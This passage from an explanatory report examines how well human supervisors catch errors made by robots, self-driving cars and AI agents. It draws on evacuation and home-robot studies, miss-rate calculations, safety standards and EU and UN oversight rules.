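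While each participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had come in through, and all 26 participants followed it.

The researchers also ran smaller, exploratory versions. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers across all versions followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). That leaves 16 people in the exploratory versions, 11 of whom followed the robot. An experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and some still followed it.

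Most of the volunteers were students, and a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. Nobody had told the volunteers about the fire, but they had come to the building for a study and had already spent the visit following this robot. According to Booth and colleagues, the robot also carried a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" that lit up during the alarm, and several people said they trusted the robot because of the sign. Someone unfamiliar with the building might reasonably think that such a robot could lead them to a nearer exit.

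Realistic danger seems to have made people more compliant. Robinette's group has also studied evacuation on a computer. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. If danger does make people more compliant, experiments in calm conditions may overestimate how readily a householder would overrule a robot when a pan is on fire.

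In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later found nearly the same compliance in a larger group. They set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 people who were not expecting it. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. But following a robot that has given no sign of being faulty may be sensible, so this figure is weak evidence of whether people catch errors.

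Booth and colleagues avoided much of the problem of people deferring to experimenters, because nobody who met their robot had spoken to a researcher beforehand. They left the robot, controlled by a hidden person, outside locked student residences at Harvard, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Of the people who came alone, only 3 of 16 let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did. Groups let it in 10 times out of 14 even without the cookies or the delivery story.

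So people do refuse a robot when no experimenter is around and it has no obvious reason to be there. A household's own robot nearly always has a plausible job, so the delivery result is more relevant here. Suspicion didn't reliably lead people to refuse. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, 13 helped it anyway.

### Knowing what the robot ought to do

Householders need to know what a properly working robot would do if they are to catch a reasoning error in time to stop the robot. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested ways of teaching people this. Thirty-nine people recruited online watched two simulated robots move around a grid. One delivered packages and avoided squares that carried a penalty, and the other had to decide whether a skateboard was worth a detour.

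Everyone watched correct demonstrations and then practised predicting the robot's route in new layouts. One group only predicted, another also explained its predictions, and the third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the right one. The third group's exercise resembles the failure training in Bahner's experiment, except that here the goal was to learn the robot's normal behaviour.

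The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either straight after the lesson or a day or so later. The thesis's abstract claims that the wrong examples and the explanations improved retention. Between the two tests, both groups that had to explain their answers improved on average and the other group got worse, but this difference was not significant. Only 8 to 12 people from each group took the second test, so the study is too small to justify recommending the method or ruling it out.

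The difference between the two robots was much clearer. In the first test, people did far better with the package robot than with the skateboard robot, whose choices involved closer trade-offs. Household decisions can also involve close trade-offs. For example, moving a hot pan out of a toddler's reach may be right even if leaving it to cool would normally be safer, so a householder who sees the robot lift the pan may not know whether to object.

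Even people who predict a robot's actions perfectly may wait until its arm movement confirms a mistake before they speak, as many did with Honda's mirror-eyed robot. A robot's clumsiness may not make people judge it more strictly. Salem and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found a humanoid robot more likeable when it sometimes made the wrong gestures, although it was less predictable.

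### Help from a distance

A remote helper could deal with some failures while the householder is out. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues tried this in a mock home in Japan (*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, 2026). A robot with an arm picked up rubbish and put it in a box on a second robot, which carried it away. OpenAI's language model o3 planned the work. When an action failed, the model could try again or request help. A person then took control through a headset, fixed the problem and reported what they had done so that the model could update its plan.

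Twelve people, eleven of them students, took part in three conditions. Each condition lasted up to 25 minutes, with six pieces of rubbish to collect.

| Who did the work | Pieces collected, on average | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person controlling both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The robots, with help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| The robots alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

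Help on request was clearly better than no help. It did worse than full remote control, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 12 people, that result is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, starting with full remote control, so they had already practised for half an hour and worked for up to 25 minutes before the robots first requested help.

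Without help, the robots often got stuck. In one typical failure, the arm dropped an object and the software kept searching for it without registering the drop. A person in the room would have spotted this immediately, but in the help condition the researchers had told participants not to step in unless the robot asked. The results therefore cover only failures for which the robot asked for help, the same limit that applies to robotaxi assistants. Hasegawa and colleagues say they did not examine in detail what happens when the robot misses its own failure or asks for help it doesn't need.

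The helpers also made errors. One participant corrected a perception error by picking up a crumpled piece of paper that the software had failed to recognise and putting it in the box, but made the two robots collide while moving one back to its starting posture. After collisions like this, the researchers put the robots back in position while the clock kept running, but in an empty house nobody would be there to do that.

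Some requests went wrong because people typed instructions when they needed to take control of the robot. Telling a robot where to look may help it find a bottle, but it won't help if the robot's arm can't grip the bottle.

Remote helpers can also lack information that anyone in the kitchen would have. An ordinary camera image doesn't show that a pan is hot, which the person who cooked dinner would know. If the robot asked for help gripping a "bowl", a helper might see that it was a pan and correct the name, but still put the hot pan in the plastic tub.

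When 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, the company said owners could schedule an employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot around that time and reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it during her test. Neither account gives an error rate for the robot working alone or for the people controlling it.

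Switching control of a home robot between a remote employee and software could make it harder to supervise. A family that has watched the robot load the dishwasher neatly under an employee's control may expect the same skill when the software takes over. They would need to know which was in control each time to judge how closely to watch.

### What happens after the first month

There is little evidence from long, unsupervised use in real homes. Salem's visitors came to a research house for a single session, Robinette's participants visited one building once, and Hasegawa's participants worked with the robots for a few hours at most. None of them had lived with a robot long enough to become complacent about it. Drivers in the four-week Massachusetts trial showed disengagement only as the weeks went by.

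Salem and colleagues called for long-term studies in people's own homes, and asked what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. Answering that would require many homes, because few would have a serious mistake to observe. The robot's records would also leave out the failures it never detected. Researchers would need a separate record of what happened in the room, probably from cameras, and many families would refuse to have cameras running in their kitchen for two years.

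## How much protection a human supervisor can be counted on to give

Companies and regulators rely on supervisors even though nobody has good figures for how many errors they catch. They usually reason that a person is watching the machine, so its errors are under control. That argument has four premises:

1. The person can detect the machine's errors.
2. The person's weaknesses are different from the machine's.
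3. The person has enough time and authority to correct an error.
4. The person performs as well in everyday use as the designers assumed.

Each of the four premises holds for some machines and some errors, but a company that relies on the argument needs all four to hold at once for the errors that could hurt someone.

### Errors a supervisor can be expected to catch

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row, then drives through the thousandth. He doubts that any driver would be ready to brake. The driver could see the sign, but would long since have stopped checking whether the car was stopping.

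People catch errors that they expect and have practised handling, so a company could limit its claim to those. Koopman accepts this for limitations that are easy to understand. If a car never responds to traffic lights, the driver knows to handle all of them. But if it responds to most of them, the driver can't tell which ones need attention, and Koopman considers that car arguably more dangerous.

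Other limitations are a matter of degree. A driver who knows that the car can't cope with fog still has to decide when haze has become fog. Koopman argues that the car itself should enforce such limits. The supervisor would then be responsible only for errors that an ordinary person can recognise, and a company could test whether people can recognise them. But the software would have to recognise fog reliably.

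### Causes that defeat the person and the machine together

A supervisor adds the most protection when their evidence differs from the machine's. If low sun washes out a camera image, the software may misread a traffic light, and a remote supervisor watching the same feed will probably misread it too. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) lists sun glare among the reasons a car's automatic fallback may work less well on the road than its designers claimed.

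Suppose glare affects 1% of junctions. The software misreads 10% of the traffic lights in glare and 0.01% of the others. The remote supervisor misses 90% of the software's errors in glare and 5% of its other errors.

| | Junctions | Software errors | Errors the supervisor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| No glare | 990,000 | 99 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 | 905 |

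If the errors were spread evenly over all the junctions, the supervisor would miss 5.85% of them, or about 64. The supervisor actually misses 14 times as many, because most of the errors happen where the supervisor can't see the light either. Testing supervisors mostly in good weather would therefore make them look far more protective than they are.

In a 1983 handbook on human reliability, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave formulas for how likely a person is to fail at a task when a related task has already failed. If the person would normally fail with probability N, that probability rises to (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 when the tasks are moderately dependent and (1 + N) ÷ 2 when they are highly dependent. A checker who normally misses 1% of errors would miss about 15% under moderate dependence and about 50% under high dependence. The formulas were meant for nuclear plant workers, but they show how much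 dependence can weaken a second check.

The cause doesn't have to be physical. The machine's own output can mislead the person who is supposed to correct it. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who wrongly takes a cue from the car's display to mean that the car has detected a pedestrian. The engineers can also be the cause. If they didn't foresee a situation, they probably neither designed the software for it nor warned the supervisors about it.

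People and machines still have partly different weaknesses. A driver can lower the sun visor, hear a siren or notice that everyone else is braking. Companies can make remote staff less likely to share the car's weaknesses by giving them a second camera angle or sound from the street. They can also program the car to slow down whenever the sun is low and ahead, so that its safety doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular error.

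### Time and permission to act

Koopman points out that people can easily need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation that takes some thought. A driver at motorway speed doesn't have that long, however diligent they are. Designers can often give the supervisor more time, for instance by having a surgical robot pause before each cut.

To have authority over a machine, supervisors need both a working stop button and permission to use it when they only suspect an error. Uber, by contrast, expected its safety drivers in Tempe to wait until a collision was imminent. If an employer faults its staff for every needless stop, they will make fewer of them, but they will probably also intervene later when the machine is wrong.

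### A better machine with a less attentive supervisor

The last premise is the hardest to rely on, because people's performance changes as the machine improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the supervisor and the test car as one combined system. Its uncaught failures depend on both:

residual risk = machine failure rate × probability that the supervisor misses a failure

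Suppose a car fails 100 times per million miles and its supervisor misses ten of those failures. New software cuts the failures to ten per million miles, but they are now so rare that the supervisor misses half of them. Five failures still get through, so a tenfold drop in failures has only halved the risk.

| Miss probability before | Miss probability after | Uncaught failures before | Uncaught failures after |
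|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

If failures become a tenth as frequent, the risk per mile rises only if the supervisor becomes more than ten times as likely to miss one. That can't happen if the supervisor was already missing at least 10% of failures, because no one can miss more than 100%. Even if that supervisor falls asleep, the risk at most returns to its earlier level. But if a supervisor who was missing 1% of failures starts missing half of them, the risk rises fivefold.

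Koopman and Osyk warn that supervisors find it harder to keep a car safe as its software matures, but the car doesn't necessarily become more dangerous. Drivers in the Rice University simulator missed about 12% of hazards even in their first ten minutes, and physicists missed about a third of the errors in radiotherapy plans. When supervisors already miss more than a tenth of errors, cutting the machine's errors tenfold can't increase the risk per mile, even if the supervisors then miss all of them. The danger that better software will increase the risk is greatest in the best-supervised operations, such as a test programme with two alert, well-trained people in each car. The people running such a programme might also be tempted to relax supervision as the software improves.

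Smaller software improvements are less certain to reduce the risk. A release that only halves the failures can raise the risk if the supervisor was missing less than half of them before. Companies usually improve their software in many small releases, so the risk could rise for a while even if it ends up much lower.

The miss probability can also rise when the supervisor is just as attentive as before. Suppose 90 of the original 100 failures are obvious and the supervisor misses 1% of them, while the other ten are subtle and the supervisor misses 91%. Ten get through on average. If engineers then fix all the obvious failures, the failure rate falls tenfold, but about nine still get through, because the supervisor was already catching nearly all the failures that the engineers fixed.

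MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, has argued that systems relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. This is plausible mainly when a company treats the supervisor as a reason to accept a worse machine. If the company releases software that fails ten times as often, and the supervisor misses half the failures, five times as many get through as with the better software and no supervisor. If the machine is unchanged, adding a supervisor can't increase the number of uncaught failures unless the supervisor causes new ones.

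### How engineers take credit for the driver

Car safety engineering lets designers count on drivers to prevent some harm. Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electronics, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and its controllability, meaning how likely a driver is to react in time to avoid the harm. Shinde and colleagues note that the four controllability classes are based on the assumption that the driver is paying attention.

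| Class | Drivers who can avoid harm | Safety level required for the most severe and common hazards |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | No special level |
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D, the strictest |

If engineers assume that drivers can cope when a part fails, they can build that part to a lower standard. Ordinary cars rely on many such assumptions. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a driver who presses harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails. A company that converts such a car to drive itself has to find and replace every one of these assumptions, perhaps without access to the original analysis.

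The evidence for a controllability class can be thin. Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, describes an industry code of practice that accepts a hazard as C2 if 20 test drivers all control it. With 95% confidence, that result shows only that at least about 85% of drivers could do so. The number of drivers needed, if none of them fails, is

n = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(share of drivers who must cope)

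Showing with 95% confidence that 90% of drivers can control a hazard requires a test in which 29 out of 29 drivers succeed. Showing that 99% can requires 299 out of 299. A good design could fail the smaller test by chance, because even if 99% of drivers can control the hazard, all 29 will succeed only about 75% of the time. Weitzel reports that engineers commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2 because proper tests would need so many people.

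ISO 26262 also mainly covers malfunctions. If working software misreads a yellow arrow, the problem falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that are unsafe even when they operate as designed.

Nuclear engineers estimate an operator's chance of error directly. In SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, analysts start with a 0.01 probability that an operator will misdiagnose a problem. They multiply it by 10 if there is barely enough time, which gives 0.1, or by 50 if the instruments are missing or misleading, which gives 0.5. The method requires analysts to consider time and displays, but its starting values are for trained control-room staff, so applying them to a tired driver would be little better than a guess.

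Koopman and Osyk would require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before a company tests cars on public roads with safety drivers. The company would have to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car fails in ways people can supervise effectively. This last condition is unusual because it restricts the car as well as the supervisor. A car that fails very rarely but swerves without warning when it does fail might not meet it. The company would need to repeat these checks after a major software release, which could change how the car fails and how closely people watch it.

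### What would justify a claimed miss rate

Shinde and colleagues propose that nobody should accept a claimed success rate for a machine fallback without the operating conditions, the time allowed, the definition of failure, the sample size and a confidence bound. The same rule would suit claims about human supervisors. A company that says its safety drivers miss fewer than 10% of errors would have to specify which errors, in what weather and how far into a shift.

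The formula for test drivers also gives the number of errors needed to test supervisors. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of errors, supervisors would have to catch 29 out of 29, and to show that they miss fewer than 1%, 299 out of 299. A single miss raises those totals to 46 and 473. The errors also need to be spread over many supervisors, because 299 catches by one exceptional driver are weak evidence of how well the others would do.

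These are totals of real errors, so reaching them can take a huge number of miles. If a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, collecting 299 takes about three million miles. Someone also has to find the errors that neither the car nor any person caught at the time, for instance by having independent reviewers check a random sample of recordings. Inserting artificial errors is quicker, but frequent errors keep people alert, so the result will probably overstate how well supervisors catch errors in ordinary use. A company could use inserted errors to find out which step in catching an error fails, and recordings of ordinary use to estimate how often it fails.

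The company should also report needless interventions and test people who have done the job for months. Otherwise it could get a low miss rate by testing nervous beginners who stop the machine all the time.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* defends the simpler approach of measuring the safety of the person and the car together. It argues that if their combined record is good enough, the tests don't inherently put the public at risk. This is the right measure for a pedestrian, who doesn't care which of the two prevented the crash. But serious crashes are rare. At the American average of about 12 deaths per billion miles, a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was doing better. By then its software would have changed many times. A good combined record also doesn't show how safe the car would be without the person.

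### What the law requires

The four European Union and United Nations rules below set out what a supervisor must be able to do, but none sets a maximum miss rate.

| Rule | Main requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | How often they must succeed |
| EU Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | A remote supervisor must get an accurate view of the machine and alerts about danger, and be able to stop it | Dangers that the machine doesn't detect |
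| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | The driver stays responsible, and the car checks that they are engaged | Whether an engaged driver notices the error |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The car asks the driver to take over, and minimises the risk if they don't | Failures that the car doesn't detect |

Article 14 takes the most account of how people fail. It names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, since a warning helped Bahner's students less than seeing an aid fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

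These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, and the earlier one to other high-risk uses, such as hiring. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

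The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, gives a more limited job to the supervisor of a driverless mobile machine, such as a robot that carries goods around a site. The supervisor may stop or restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is off. The machine itself must provide the essential safety functions without constant human attention. This is more realistic than expecting someone to watch a screen all day, but the supervisor still depends on the machine's alerts.

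Of the two UN rules, Regulation 171 depends far more on the driver keeping watch. Approval tests could examine more closely how well drivers do this. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether to make human factors part of vehicle approval.

### Blame and the case for keeping a person

A supervisor who gives little protection against errors can still be useful to a company as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what the technology did.

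Operators can share responsibility for a crash. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, was streaming a television show and could have chosen not to. But her share doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company that designed the job and failed to check how she was doing it. Blaming an inattentive driver also won't prevent the next crash. When someone attributes a crash to one, Koopman suggests asking whether the car detected that the driver wasn't paying attention and, if so, whether it did anything to reduce the risk.

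Koopman has nearly the opposite worry about remote assistants, that nobody will be responsible. His thought experiment in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* starts with a tram driver who mistakes a red light for green and presses the accelerator. He then moves the driver to a remote office, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and has the software ask for help only when it is unsure about the light. Finally, the company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and says that the software does all the driving. Pressing "go" still sends the vehicle through a red light, as in Waymo's San Francisco case.

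Koopman concludes that such an assistant should have the same duty of care to other road users as a driver. One practical reason is that victims of a person's negligence can usually pursue the employer as well, whereas proving a product defective is expensive and more likely to fail. His proposal could still push blame onto assistants who had a blurred image and a badly worded question. To avoid creating another crumple zone, courts would have to consider what the company gave the assistant to work with.

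Ben Green made a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Under his proposal, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, and the public would get a say before the system went into use. Green was writing about software that advises officials, but the same requirements could apply to carmakers or hospitals.

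Removing the human supervisor would not necessarily make an unchanged machine safer. Waymo's own simulations indicate that its safety drivers in Arizona prevented 29 contacts that the software alone would not have avoided. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent working on a computer might take, so testing before release can't find all the errors. This applies at least as much to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. A person may recognise a danger that no engineer thought of, but needs enough time to act.

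Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the judgement that oversight requires. Some of their evidence is preliminary, including people's own reports and an early study of essay writing, but their recommendations don't depend on it. They want developers to build in pauses at important decisions and help people regain an understanding of what the system is doing. They want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. These measures cost money and slow the machine down, so a company that counts on a supervisor to control risk should account for both when deciding whether the machine is worth using.
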